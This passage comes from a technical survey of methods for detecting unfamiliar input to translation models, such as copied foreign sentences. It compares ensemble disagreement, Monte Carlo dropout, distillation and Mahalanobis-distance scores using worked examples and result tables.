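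Their results also give some direct support for using disagreement to detect unfamiliar text. In one family of language models, disagreement was higher for music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and computer-checked proofs than for ordinary web text, at all four model sizes shown. These are averages over whole collections, so they do not show how well disagreement would separate individual unfamiliar sentences from familiar ones.

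### Errors that every member shares

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call errors common to all members "invisible", because no measure of disagreement can reveal them. This objection is the most relevant to copying. If every member copies a German sentence with the same confidence, their predictions contain no sign that it is unfamiliar, and neither a better formula for disagreement nor more members trained in the same way would change that.

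Making the members more diverse is an obvious response, but the method matters. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded members for disagreeing during training, which raised disagreement at every model size, mainly by making the individual members worse. Members that share part of their training are even less diverse, which limits ensembles built from a single pretrained model.

An ensemble can also combine models with different origins. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats knowledge uncertainty as uncertainty about which model to choose, and measures it by comparing different language models. In translation, members trained on different corpora might respond differently to a foreign sentence, especially if some of the corpora contained few copies. Malinin and Gales trained all the members for each language pair on the same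 corpus, so their results do not show whether members trained on different corpora would have detected the German sentences.

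## Cheaper substitutes for a full ensemble

An ensemble of ten models takes about ten times as much computation as a single model, both to train and to run, since all ten have to process every sentence. In Malinin and Gales's ensembles, each English-German model took 193,000 training steps and each English-French model took 800,000. Four to six models gave most of the improvement in translation, but that test did not measure how well they detected unfamiliar text.

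Developers can reduce the compute needed for training by taking several models from one training run, or by making one model behave like several. To reduce the compute needed to run the system as well, they can train a single model to reproduce the ensemble's predictions.

### Several models from one training run

Checkpoints are copies of a model saved at regular intervals during training. Malinin and Gales built an English-German ensemble from the last ten checkpoints of a single run. Its joint-sequence RMI scored 73.2% on French and 82.3% on German, compared with 79.6% and 89.2% for an ensemble of ten separately trained models. Both ensembles scored 75.0% on audiobook transcripts. The checkpoint ensemble's loss was largest on the languages that the models tend to copy.

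Given how similar such models are, one might have expected a larger loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small character-level language models that shared the first part of their training and then saw the remaining data in different orders. Compared with fully separate models, they lost a share of their disagreement equal to about

0.857 × (shared fraction of training)^0.445

Sharing half of the training removes about 63% of the disagreement, and sharing 90% would remove about 82%. But the ROC-AUC stays the same if disagreement shrinks in the same proportion on familiar and unfamiliar sentences.

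A snapshot ensemble also comes from one training run. After ordinary training, the learning rate rises and falls in cycles, and the program saves one model per cycle. The learning rate controls how far each step moves the parameters. In *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, five snapshots took 1.5 times as long to train as one model, while five separate models took five times as long. MI detected unfamiliar text about equally well with either ensemble, with differences of less than four percentage points on every test set.

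### Monte Carlo dropout and BLEU variance

Dropout is a common training technique that switches off random units in a network at each step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any one. All the units are normally on when the model translates, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching units off at random and runs the model several times on the same input, so each run uses a slightly different network. Xiao and colleagues justify this with an earlier result by Gal, which treats training with dropout as approximately finding all the parameter settings that the data make plausible. The method needs only one trained model, but ten runs take ten times as much computation as one.

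To compare the runs, Xiao and colleagues devised a score called BLEU variance. The variance of a number is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. They applied the same idea to sentences, using one minus the BLEU overlap, on a scale of 0 to 1, as the difference between two translations. Leaving out the constant factor of one half, the score for N outputs is

(1 / (N(N − 1))) × Σ (1 − BLEU(y_i, y_j))²

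where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different outputs.

Suppose three runs produce the translations A, B and C. The BLEU overlap is 0.6 between A and B, 0.5 between A and C, and 0.2 between B and C, whichever sentence serves as the reference. The squared differences from 1 are 0.16, 0.25 and 0.64, and the score is their average, 0.35. Xiao and colleagues multiplied their scores by 10,000, which would make this one 3,500.

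The method also returns the output that differs least from the others as its translation. The differences add up to 0.9 for A, 1.2 for B and 1.3 for C, so the system returns A. Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses among samples in much the same way.

### Testing a German-English model on Dutch

Xiao and colleagues trained a German-English Transformer on 4.6 million sentence pairs, then ran it ten times with dropout on each of 3,000 German news sentences and 3,000 Dutch sentences from news commentary. The training data also contained news commentary, so subject matter should not have made the Dutch sentences unfamiliar.

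BLEU variance clearly separated Dutch from German. The average score for Dutch rose from about 4,800 for the shortest outputs to 7,000 for the longest, while the German average stayed between 1,500 and 2,800 at every length. Differences in sentence length therefore do not explain the separation.

The researchers also ranked the mixed set by certainty and measured the quality of the most certain translations. BLEU variance did much better than the probability of the beam search output, whether that probability came from the ordinary model or from an average over dropout runs. On German alone, with this much training data, all the scores performed similarly.

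The published results are histograms and averages rather than ROC-AUC scores, so they cannot be compared directly with those of Malinin and Gales. Xiao and colleagues also caution that such approximations may underestimate a model's uncertainty, so some unfamiliar sentences could go undetected.

### What happens if every run copies

If all ten runs returned the Dutch sentence unchanged, every pair of outputs would have a BLEU overlap of 1 and the score would be zero, so no German sentence could score lower. If nine runs copied the sentence and one produced a completely different output, that output would appear in 18 of the 90 ordered pairs. The score would still be only 0.2, or 2,000 on the published scale, which is within the range of the German averages.

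Comparing only the finished translations ignores differences in confidence. The Dutch test succeeded because the model's outputs were inconsistent. Its translations of one long sentence about debtor countries contained strings such as "rivalrivalrival", and the sentence scored 8,617.

Malinin and Gales calculated the same score, which they call cross-BLEU, from the outputs of their ten English-German models. It reached 80.8% on scrambled English but, as the previous section showed, did worse than guessing on French and German. They had trained the models separately because earlier comparisons had found that this produced better ensembles than other methods, including dropout. The failure was therefore probably due to copying rather than too little variety among the models. Cross-BLEU also takes a lot of computation, since every model has to translate the sentence separately.

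### The variance of a translation's probability

A simpler score needs only one translation from the whole ensemble. Each member m assigns the translation y a probability P_m(y). If y has L tokens, the member's typical probability per token is

p_m = P_m(y)^(1/L)

and the score is the variance of p_m across the members. For a French copy to which one member gives 0.99 per token and another 0.80, the average is 0.895 and the variance is 0.095², or 0.009. If the two members gave an ordinary translation 0.70 and 0.66 per token, the variance would be only 0.0004.

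Taking the Lth root matters because the probability of a whole sentence can be extremely small. Two members might give the same output probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹⁴, which differ by a factor of 10,000, but their variance is almost zero. On scrambled English, the variance of whole-sentence probabilities scored 33.7%, while the per-token version scored 88.7%.

The next table compares this score with RMI for the English-German ensemble of Malinin and Gales. All scores are per token, and those for five hypotheses use a temperature of 10.

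| Score | French, one hypothesis | French, five | German, one hypothesis | German, five | Scrambled English, five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMI, chain-rule | 72.1% | 74.8% | 80.1% | 82.1% | 96.9% |
| RMI, joint-sequence | 70.9% | 79.6% | 76.0% | 89.2% | 96.5% |
| Variance of probability | 76.4% | 77.7% | 82.7% | 90.0% | 88.7% |
| Variance of log-probability | 71.1% | 72.2% | 78.3% | 86.2% | 93.0% |

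With one hypothesis, the variance of probability beat both forms of RMI on French and German. With five hypotheses, joint-sequence RMI was about two points better than the variance on French and one point worse on German. These gaps are small enough that another ensemble might reverse them. RMI had a clearer advantage on scrambled English.

The formula suggests why the variance of probability does well on copies. If the members' log-probabilities per token vary by a small amount s, their probabilities vary by about s times the average probability. If s is 0.1, the probabilities vary by 0.097 for a copy with an average probability of 0.97, but by only 0.05 for a translation with an average of 0.5. After squaring, the copy scores nearly four times as high, even though the log-probabilities vary equally.

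The high confidence that makes entropy misleading therefore raises the variance of probability. This score is lower for scrambled sentences because the model's outputs for them are less probable. That would explain why the variance of log-probability did better on scrambled English and worse on French and German. The variance of probability is a reasonable choice for detecting copying, but RMI is safer if the system must also catch garbled text.

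Both scores still require running the whole ensemble. The variance saves memory because the system stores one number per member for each hypothesis, instead of a probability for every vocabulary token at every step. Joint-sequence RMI needs equally little memory.

### Training one model to reproduce the ensemble's spread

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another model or an ensemble, the teacher. In ordinary distillation, the student learns only the ensemble's averaged prediction. It translates nearly as well as the ensemble, but it cannot reproduce the members' disagreement, because an average of 0.97 looks the same whether or not they agreed. The only score left is the entropy of the student's prediction. In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, this entropy scored 15.6% on French for an English-German student.

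Distribution distillation also teaches the student how much the members' predictions differed. The student in that paper predicts a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of token probabilities. Its parameters are an average prediction and a precision, which is high when the members agree.

The researchers could not get the student to learn by directly maximising the likelihood of the members' predictions. With 40,000 tokens, the many tokens with tiny probabilities dominated the training signal. They instead calculated a target for each step, using the ensemble's averaged prediction and a precision of

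(K − 1) / (2 × RMI)

where K is the size of the vocabulary. (The paper writes out the sum in the denominator without calling it RMI.) An RMI of 0.095, as in the earlier example of a copied token, gives a precision of about 210,000. An RMI of 0.0015, as for the familiar word in that example, gives about 13 million. The student therefore learns, in effect, to predict the RMI of each token without running the ensemble.

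| Unfamiliar input | RMI, ensemble of ten | RMI, student |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobook transcripts | 73.7% | 78.5% |
| Scrambled English | 97.4% | 97.1% |
| German | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| French | 73.6% | 60.1% |

The student had a BLEU score of 29.5, about halfway between a single model and the ensemble. It matched the ensemble at detecting scrambled English and beat it on transcripts, but scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on foreign languages. This is probably because the student learned from the ensemble's predictions for the original training data. The source sentences in that data are meant to be English, so the student had little from which to learn how the ensemble's members disagree about French.

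### Learning the spread of the logits

*Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* avoids the Dirichlet distribution by training a student to model the ensemble's logits, the raw scores that a network's last layer converts into probabilities. For every token in the vocabulary, the student predicts the centre μ and width σ of a Laplace distribution. This distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve, so one unusual ensemble member has less influence on the fit.

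Training adjusts μ and σ to reduce the average, over members and tokens, of

|z_m − μ| / σ + ln σ

where z_m is member m's logit for a token. If only one token at one step mattered, the best μ would be the median of the members' logits, and the best σ their average distance from it. For example, suppose five members give a copied token probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. The method first shifts the logits so that they equal the logarithms of these probabilities. The best μ is then ln 0.95, or −0.051, and the best σ is 0.058. The full training procedure also includes ordinary distillation, which keeps the student's translations close to the ensemble's.

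The system translates using only the centres of the predicted distributions. To score an input, it draws several sets of logits from those distributions, converts each set into probabilities and calculates MI as if each set came from a different ensemble member. The network runs only once per step. The smaller of the two students tested has 77.8 million parameters, compared with 304.5 million for an ensemble of five. Training the snapshot ensemble and then the student took about twice as long as training a single model.

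The tests used three kinds of unfamiliar English text. The table shows the ROC-AUC of MI for five separately trained models and for student models that learned from five snapshots.

| Translation model | Unfamiliar text | Ensemble of five | Dirichlet student | Laplace student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German | Medical | 61.9% | 57.1% | 73.1% |
| English-German | Reddit comments | 63.7% | 65.6% | 66.8% |
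| English-German | Wikipedia | 44.0% | 36.2% | 48.8% |
| English-Russian | Medical | 53.2% | 52.9% | 63.4% |
| English-Russian | Reddit comments | 69.0% | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| English-Russian | Wikipedia | 60.3% | 60.0% | 70.2% |

Surprisingly, the student detects unfamiliar text better than the ensemble. To find out why, the researchers fitted Laplace distributions to the English-German ensemble's logits as it translated, then calculated MI from samples of those distributions. The detection score rose to 72.1% on medical text and 55.4% on Wikipedia, but fell to 56.1% on Reddit comments. Much of the student's advantage on medical text and Wikipedia therefore seems to come from the Laplace distribution rather than from distillation.

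Sentence length may also have contributed. The ensemble's total uncertainty fell as its outputs grew longer, and the medical and Wikipedia sentences are longer on average than the familiar news. The student's total uncertainty was almost unrelated to length. This could help with long copied sentences, whose many easy tokens lower an average score. But all the unfamiliar text in these tests was English, so they do not show whether the student would detect French. The Dirichlet student did much worse than its ensemble on French.

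### Cheap ensembles of language models

Training several large language models from scratch is rarely practical, so researchers often start from one pretrained model and train several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of additional parameters. The resulting models are very alike. In experiments by Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, pairs of models that differed only in their adapters disagreed two to four times less than pairs that were fully fine-tuned from the same checkpoint.

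*Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk* describes a way to learn a distribution over a model's parameters during training and draw several models from it. Output quality improved more when the models' predictions were more diverse. The combined score also helped decide when the system should decline to answer.

Smaller models can also replace the ensemble's members. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) measures disagreement among up to nine small "draft" models, trained in groups of three on separate parts of the data. A version that needs less computation adds random noise to a single draft model. However, *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025) reports that methods that train one student for each member tend to lose much of the ensemble's uncertainty when the students are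 smaller than their teachers, and that Dirichlet students do even worse, partly because their training is unstable.

*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports better results with Dirichlet students. When trained from one teacher, they had lower calibration error than ordinary students, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy more closely, but ordinary students remained competitive when trained from another. The experiments covered only text classification, where the model picks one label instead of writing a sentence.

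*Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) trains a student to predict how widely the meanings of a language model's answers would vary under repeated sampling. The student's prediction replaces the sampling, but the student learns from the variety of only one model's outputs. If that model copied the same sentence every time, the student would learn to predict almost no variation, so this method has the same weakness as BLEU variance.

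A detector can work without imitating an ensemble. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) found that low-compute scores based on how densely the training data surround an input often detected unfamiliar text better than full ensembles.

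## Scores that measure distance from the training data

Entropy and ensemble disagreement both depend on the probabilities that a model gives to its output, which copying can distort. Density scores instead use the vectors that the network computes while it processes a sentence. They estimate how densely the training data surround the input. If the input's vectors lie far from those of the training sentences, the input is probably unfamiliar, however confident the model is about its output.

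### Calculating the Mahalanobis distance

The most common density score is the Mahalanobis distance. Ren and colleagues and Vazhentsev and colleagues both applied it to translation models, in four steps:

1. Run the encoder on a large sample of training sentences and keep the vectors from its last layer, one for each source token.
2. Average the vectors of each sentence to get a single vector z.
3. Calculate the mean μ of these sentence vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together.
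4. Calculate z for the new input in the same way. Its score is

u(x) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Strictly, this is the square of the distance, but squaring doesn't change the ranking. Ren and colleagues used 100,000 training sentences and vectors with 512 coordinates. The sample must contain more sentences than the vectors have coordinates, or Σ has no inverse.

Suppose the vectors had only two coordinates. Across the training sentences, each coordinate has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. For a sentence at (a, b), the score is then

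u = (a² − 1.6ab + b²) / 0.36

A sentence at (1, 1) scores 1.1 and one at (1, −1) scores 10, although both are the same Euclidean distance from the mean. If the training vectors follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, 57% of familiar sentences score above 1.1 but only 0.7% score above 10. Each coordinate of the second sentence is typical on its own, but the combination is rare.

### Encoder vectors and decoder vectors

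The encoder runs before the decoder, so its vectors are the same whether the model goes on to translate the sentence or copy it. Confident copying therefore cannot lower a score computed from those vectors. A system can also use the score to reject an input before spending time generating output. When Hofmann and colleagues timed a summarisation model on a batch of 32 texts, encoding took 28 milliseconds, computing the Mahalanobis distance took half a millisecond, and generating the summaries took 35 seconds.

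One can also apply the procedure to the decoder's last-layer vectors, averaged over the output tokens, which do depend on what the model writes. But a decoder that is copying French behaves much as it does when it correctly copies a name, and its training data may even have contained whole copied sentences. Its vectors may therefore be fairly close to those from the training data.

An encoder score might also fail, because ordinary translation training does not ensure that the encoder gives a French sentence an unusual vector. The score therefore has to be tested.

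### Tests on French with a pretrained model

Vazhentsev and colleagues fine-tuned mBART, the multilingual model described earlier, to translate from English to German on 5.9 million sentence pairs and from English to Russian on 62 million. They trained five models for each language pair with different random seeds. The unfamiliar inputs were French news, audiobook transcripts, Reddit comments and scrambled English.

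The table shows the ROC-AUC of five scores. The first three are averages over single models, and the last two use the ensemble of five models.

| Model and unfamiliar input | Encoder distance | Decoder distance | Output probability | Total uncertainty | RMI, chain-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German, scrambled | 100% | 86% | 55% | 58% | 77% |
| English-German, French | 92% | 67% | 33% | 30% | 58% |
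| English-German, transcripts | 100% | 94% | 78% | 73% | 97% |
| English-German, Reddit | 75% | 65% | 58% | 64% | 66% |
| English-Russian, scrambled | 95% | 77% | 88% | 88% | 82% |
| English-Russian, French | 74% | 47% | 88% | 83% | 65% |
| English-Russian, transcripts | 86% | 75% | 98% | 89% | 95% |
| English-Russian, Reddit | 72% | 60% | 74% | 81% | 70% |

The English-German model copied French sentences with high probability, but encoder distance still detected French well. One copied sentence was "Son côté humain est ressorti", raconte-t-il. On a scale from 0 to 1, its uncertainty was 0.05 by output probability and 0.97 by encoder distance. Decoder distance did much worse than encoder distance on French for both language pairs, which is expected if it depends more on the model's output.

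The ensembles did poorly on French input to the English-German model. The paper reports that most ensemble scores were below chance, but in its full results seven of the 14 were below 50% and one was exactly 50%. Six of those seven measured total uncertainty or the average entropy of the members, which copying lowers directly. The best score was chain-rule RMI with per-sequence averaging, at 86%, but it reached only 45% on French for the English-Russian models.

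Encoder distance also had failures, all with the English-Russian models. Output probability beat it by 14 percentage points on French and 12 on audiobook transcripts, and total uncertainty beat it by 9 on Reddit comments. The alphabet may explain the French result. A model trained to write Russian rarely produces long runs of Latin letters, so it is less likely to copy French, and its output probabilities remain informative. The amount of training data also differed between the language pairs, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the alphabet.

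Across the eight tests, encoder distance never scored below 72%, while output probability ranged from 33% to 98%. That makes encoder distance the safer choice for a developer who does not know whether a model copies.

The audiobook transcripts printed in the paper are entirely in capital letters, so the perfect score on them may partly reflect capitalization. A large distance also does not always mean a bad translation. The English-German model translated "Du chant classique pour adolescents" as "Klassisches Gesang für Jugendliche", which has a grammatical error but the right meaning, even though its distance score was 0.99. mBART's pretraining had included French, so French was unfamiliar only as input for this translation task.

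### Choices that change the distance

A few foreign sentences in the training data can lower the scores of new ones. Suppose 1% of the source sentences in an English-German corpus are actually German, and they lie 10 standard deviations from the English ones in some direction. Including them nearly doubles the variance in that direction, which cuts the score of a new German sentence from 100 to about 49.

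Vazhentsev and colleagues also tested robust density estimation, a variant that limits the influence of such outliers on the covariance. It first compresses the vectors, keeping the directions in which the training data vary most. The variant improved the English-Russian result on transcripts from 86% to 100%, but reduced the English-German result on French from 92% to 61%. The reduction may have occurred because the compression discards directions that vary little among English sentences but distinguish them from French ones.

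Results also depend on how the token vectors are combined. For the English-Russian models given transcripts, averaging the last layer's vectors scored 86%, while averaging across all the layers and then taking the largest value of each coordinate scored 13%. A distance score can reverse its ranking, as entropy can, so developers need to test the exact version they plan to use.

In another experiment, on question answering rather than translation, Vazhentsev and colleagues gave Russian questions to T5, a model that answers questions in English. Encoder distance detected them perfectly. MI scored 7%, ranking nearly all the Russian questions as safer than the English ones, even though the different alphabet made them easy to detect.

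### Why these ensembles did worse than earlier ones

Total uncertainty did about as badly on French here as it had for Malinin and Gales, at 30% compared with 27%. The disagreement scores were much weaker here, with chain-rule RMI falling from 75% to 58% and joint-sequence RMI from 80% to 42%.

The most likely reason is that the ensembles were trained differently. Malinin and Gales trained their ten models from scratch, whereas the five mBART models started from the same pretrained parameters, and their seeds affected only the translation training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found with small language models that ensemble members disagree less when they share part of their training.

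The published scores contain a further sign of this. With per-token averaging, MI, EPKL and RMI had the same ROC-AUC, to the nearest percentage point, in each of the eight translation tests. Total uncertainty and average member entropy also matched each other in every test. When members' predictions are very close, the three disagreement measures are nearly proportional, so they rank sentences in nearly the same order, and total uncertainty almost equals average member entropy. A programming error could produce the same pattern, but the three disagreement measures differed in some of the paper's summarisation tests.

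Shared pretraining could also have made the five models copy more uniformly, since mBART learned to reproduce whole sentences before it learned to translate, and all five inherited that skill. The English-German model copied some scrambled English, on which MI scored 77%, compared with 97% for the models trained from scratch. Vazhentsev and colleagues did not train an ensemble from scratch, so their results do not separate the loss due to shared pretraining from the loss due to having half as many members.

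The poor results are therefore evidence against ensembles built with little compute from pretrained models, more than against disagreement in general. Such ensembles are still slow to run. Scoring the test sentences with the ensemble took 9,533 seconds, compared with 834 seconds to translate them with one model. Extracting the vectors and calculating encoder distances took 152 seconds.

### Comparing the input with ordinary web text

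A sentence can be far from the training average for reasons that have little to do with its source, such as being unusually long. Ren and colleagues corrected for this with a second mean and covariance, calculated from 100,000 sentences of general web text. Their score, the relative Mahalanobis distance, is

u(x) = (distance from the training data) − (distance from the web text)

using the squared distance both times. Suppose two sentences both have a training distance of 10, and their distances from web text are 9 and 0.5. The first is odd by any standard and scores 1. The second is ordinary web text that happens to be unlike the training data, and it scores 9.5.

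The next table gives results for an English-French Transformer trained on data from the 2015 annual translation competition. Both scores use encoder vectors. The last column gives the BLEU score of the model's translations, which was 41.8 on familiar text.

| Unfamiliar text | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film subtitles | 90.0% | 96.9% | 22.8 |
| Information technology | 82.8% | 95.9% | 28.3 |
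| Koran | 73.7% | 95.7% | 12.9 |
| Reddit comments | 66.8% | 94.3% | 32.0 |
| News discussions | 67.1% | 86.6% | 30.9 |
| Medical | 70.4% | 84.0% | 34.2 |
| News from 2014 | 53.4% | 79.8% | 39.8 |
| Legal | 51.1% | 38.9% | 53.8 |

The correction helped on every set except the legal texts, which neither score detected. That failure is less serious than it looks, since the model translated legal texts better than familiar ones. (The 2014 news is the set that Malinin and Gales used as familiar text.)

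A simple classifier trained to tell training vectors from web vectors did about as well as the relative distance on average. Ren and colleagues show that the two methods are equivalent if both kinds of text have the same covariance. In their summarisation tests, the relative distance better distinguished degrees of unfamiliarity. It placed articles from other news publishers between the familiar articles and casual dialogue, whereas the classifier's scores for those articles and the dialogue largely overlapped.

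All these texts were in English, so the results don't show whether the relative distance would detect French. A French sentence is probably far from both the English training data and the English web text, so subtracting one distance from the other could remove some of the signal, unless the web text varies more than the training data in the direction of French. A developer who expects foreign input can compare the plain and relative versions before choosing.

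### Combining distance with the model's confidence

Distance from the training data predicts unfamiliarity better than it predicts translation quality. Ren and colleagues measured how well different scores ranked translations by quality, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for an unrelated one. On familiar text, perplexity reached 0.31 and relative encoder distance reached 0.15. With unfamiliar text mixed in, perplexity reached 0.29 and relative encoder distance reached 0.20.

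Adding the two scores worked better than using either alone. The scores have different scales, so the researchers first converted each to a percentile. A sentence with higher perplexity than 30% of the others and a greater distance than 90% of them would score 120. On the mixed set, the sum reached 0.36, slightly above the 0.34 of COMET, a separate network trained on human judgements of translations.

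Ren and colleagues explain the gain by treating perplexity as an estimate of data uncertainty and distance as an estimate of knowledge uncertainty. The sum of the two percentiles could still miss copying. A copied French sentence might be at the 5th percentile for perplexity and the 95th for distance, which gives the same total of 100 as a sentence at the 50th percentile on both. A system that has to catch copying should therefore also flag any input whose distance alone is very high.

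### What averaging the tokens hides

Averaging a sentence's token vectors can remove what makes the sentence unusual. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with two-token sentences in which each token's vector has two numbers. Familiar sentences have one token near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar sentences have one near (−1, 1) and the other near (1, −1). All of these sentences average to about (0, 0), so no score based on the average can separate the two kinds.

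Their method, AP-OOD, gives the tokens unequal weights. It builds on the fact that the Mahalanobis distance is a sum of squared differences along a set of directions w:

Σ (w·z − w·μ)²

For each direction w, AP-OOD replaces the plain average z with a weighted average. A token with vector v has a weight proportional to exp(β w·v), so tokens whose vectors point along w count for more. AP-OOD calculates μ with the same kind of weighting, over all the tokens in the training sample. If β is zero, the weights are equal, and the method can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance for sentences of the same length.

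In the two-token example with w = (1, 1) and β = 1, a familiar sentence has w·v = 2 for one token and −2 for the other. Their weights are 0.98 and 0.02, so the weighted average of w·v is about 1.93. In an unfamiliar sentence, w·v is 0 for both tokens, so the average is 0. The average for the training data is about 1.93, so a familiar sentence scores 0 and an unfamiliar one about 3.7.

AP-OOD learns its directions from familiar sentences, while the translation model stays fixed. Training reduces the distances of these sentences, and a penalty keeps the directions from shrinking to zero. The method can also learn from examples of unfamiliar text, if a developer has any.

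### Results for English to French

Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on an English-French Transformer with most of the unfamiliar sets that Ren and colleagues used. The table compares the perplexity results from both studies and includes the newer study's results for entropy and for AP-OOD on decoder vectors.

| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity, 2022 study | Perplexity, 2026 study | Entropy, 2026 study | AP-OOD, 2026 study |
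|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology | 34.3% | 91.3% | 74.9% | 94.4% |
| Film subtitles | 35.9% | 91.3% | 70.4% | 91.4% |
| Medical | 36.3% | 73.1% | 50.5% | 78.7% |
| Koran | 65.7% | 71.8% | 86.0% | 81.5% |
| Legal | 39.2% | 45.1% | 53.4% | 57.4% |
| News discussions, first set | 49.6% | 72.8% | 73.8% | 75.7% |
| News discussions, second set | 49.4% | 73.4% | 72.6% | 75.4% |
| News from 2014 | 57.0% | 59.2% | 71.0% | 64.6% |
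| Mean | 45.9% | 72.3% | 69.1% | 77.4% |

AP-OOD had the best mean score, but entropy beat it on the Koran and the 2014 news. On medical text, entropy was no better than guessing, while perplexity and AP-OOD both scored above 70%.

Perplexity performed very differently in the two studies, although both used a Transformer of the same basic size and the same training corpus. Its score rose from well below chance to above 90% on two sets, while the mean score for encoder Mahalanobis distance rose only from 69.4% to 71.0%. The older model had trained for 2 million steps and the newer one for 100,000, with a different training algorithm, but neither study tested whether this caused the difference. Whatever the cause, a good result for perplexity on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

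Even the best average leaves many errors. Hofmann and colleagues also report FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs that a detector lets through when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. It was 70% for AP-OOD and 77% for perplexity. When AP-OOD could also learn from 100,000 web sentences as examples of unfamiliar text, the encoder version's mean ROC-AUC rose to 88% and its FPR95 fell to 49%. (The version without these examples was not entirely independent of web text, because the researchers used some to choose its settings.)

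These tests changed the subject and style of the text but not its language, so they give little evidence about how well the scores detect copied foreign sentences. Without web examples, AP-OOD did better on decoder vectors than on encoder vectors, with means of 77.4% and 74.8%. In the mBART results on French, however, decoder distance did far worse than encoder distance. The encoder version of AP-OOD therefore seems more likely to detect copying, but no one has yet reported testing it on foreign input to a translation model.

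### Does translation have high or low data uncertainty?

Hofmann and colleagues say that translation has low data uncertainty compared with summarisation, while Malinin and Gales say that it has high data uncertainty compared with speech recognition. Both claims can be true, because translation can lie between summarisation and speech recognition.

Hofmann and colleagues use the contrast between the two tasks to explain why perplexity and entropy competed with distance scores in translation but not in summarisation. Their figures only partly support this explanation. Perplexity had a higher mean ROC-AUC in translation than in summarisation (72% against 64%), but entropy had a lower one (69% against 79%). The unfamiliar texts also differed between the tasks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data uncertainty.

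### Distance scores for general-purpose language models

General-purpose language models usually have no separate encoder, but researchers can take vectors from the model as it reads the input. Hofmann and colleagues did this with Pythia-160M, a small language model whose training data are public. Averaged over five collections of text, including tweets, clinical notes and company reports, the ROC-AUC was 87% for AP-OOD, 78% for perplexity and 68% for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

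These scores are harder to apply to the large models now common in translation. Developers often keep the training data private, so outsiders cannot calculate the mean and covariance that the scores require. The data are also so broad, and the training has so many stages, that it is unclear which text should count as unfamiliar. A developer could instead measure distance from a sample of the text that a particular system is meant to translate. This would detect French sent to an English-German service, even if the underlying model translates French well.

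## How to build and test a detector

A detector for a translation service needs a definition of familiar text, one or more scores and a threshold for each score. The definition comes first, because every test result depends on it.

### Deciding what counts as familiar

Malinin and Gales used the news set newstest2014 as familiar text, while Hofmann and colleagues used it as unfamiliar text for an English-French model trained on data from the 2015 edition of the competition that newstest2014 comes from. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar sentences, Hofmann and colleagues' AP-OOD method also accepted 94% of newstest2014, so it barely separated the two.

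That may not be a fault, because Ren and colleagues' English-French model translated this set almost as well as its familiar text, so a service would have little reason to reject it. Labelling the set as unfamiliar still affects the published averages. AP-OOD let through an average of 70.4% of unfamiliar sentences over eight sets, or 67.0% without newstest2014.

Hofmann and colleagues define an input as unfamiliar if its probability under the distribution of familiar text is below some level ε. The developer has to choose which text represents that distribution and how rare an input must be to count as unfamiliar. A sensible choice of text is a sample of what the service is meant to translate, prepared in the same way as real input. The developer should set part of this sample aside for choosing thresholds.

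Unfamiliar text is harder to define for general-purpose language models because training on web-scale data blurs the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text, as *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes. One solution is to control the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain almost no typing errors. The researchers then varied how unfamiliar the text was by choosing what share of the words to give one typo each. Few developers can control the training data in this way for the model behind a real service.

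For a service built on a general model, "unfamiliar" can instead mean outside the service's purpose, so the detector enforces a rule about what the service accepts. It could also mean text the model translates badly, such as text in a language with little training data. Detecting such text requires judging the translations, which is a different task from recognising unusual inputs.

### Unfamiliar inputs and bad translations

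The scores that work best for finding bad translations can be poor for detecting unfamiliar input, and vice versa. In Malinin and Gales's news test, output probability found bad English-German translations better than any measure of disagreement, with a rejection ratio of 45.8% against 28.9% for joint-sequence RMI. But when the task was to detect French input, with one hypothesis per sentence, output probability had a ROC-AUC of 18.5%, against 70.9% for joint-sequence RMI.

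To calculate the rejection ratio, one replaces the translations with human references, starting with those that have the highest uncertainty score, and plots the average remaining error after each replacement. A random order gives a straight line on average. The best possible order replaces the worst translations first. The ratio is the area between the random line and the score's curve, divided by the area between the random line and the best curve.

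Suppose four translations have BLEU scores of 10, 30, 40 and 60. Their errors, measured as the distance from 100, are 90, 70, 60 and 40.

| Order of replacement | Average error at the start | After one | After two | After three | After four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, on average | 65 | 48.75 | 32.5 | 16.25 | 0 |
| Best possible | 65 | 42.5 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| A score that swaps the two worst | 65 | 47.5 | 25 | 10 | 0 |

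Compared with random order, the score's gains add up to 15 and the best order's gains add up to 20, so the rejection ratio is 75%. The ratio is negative if ordering by the score tends to replace the good translations first.

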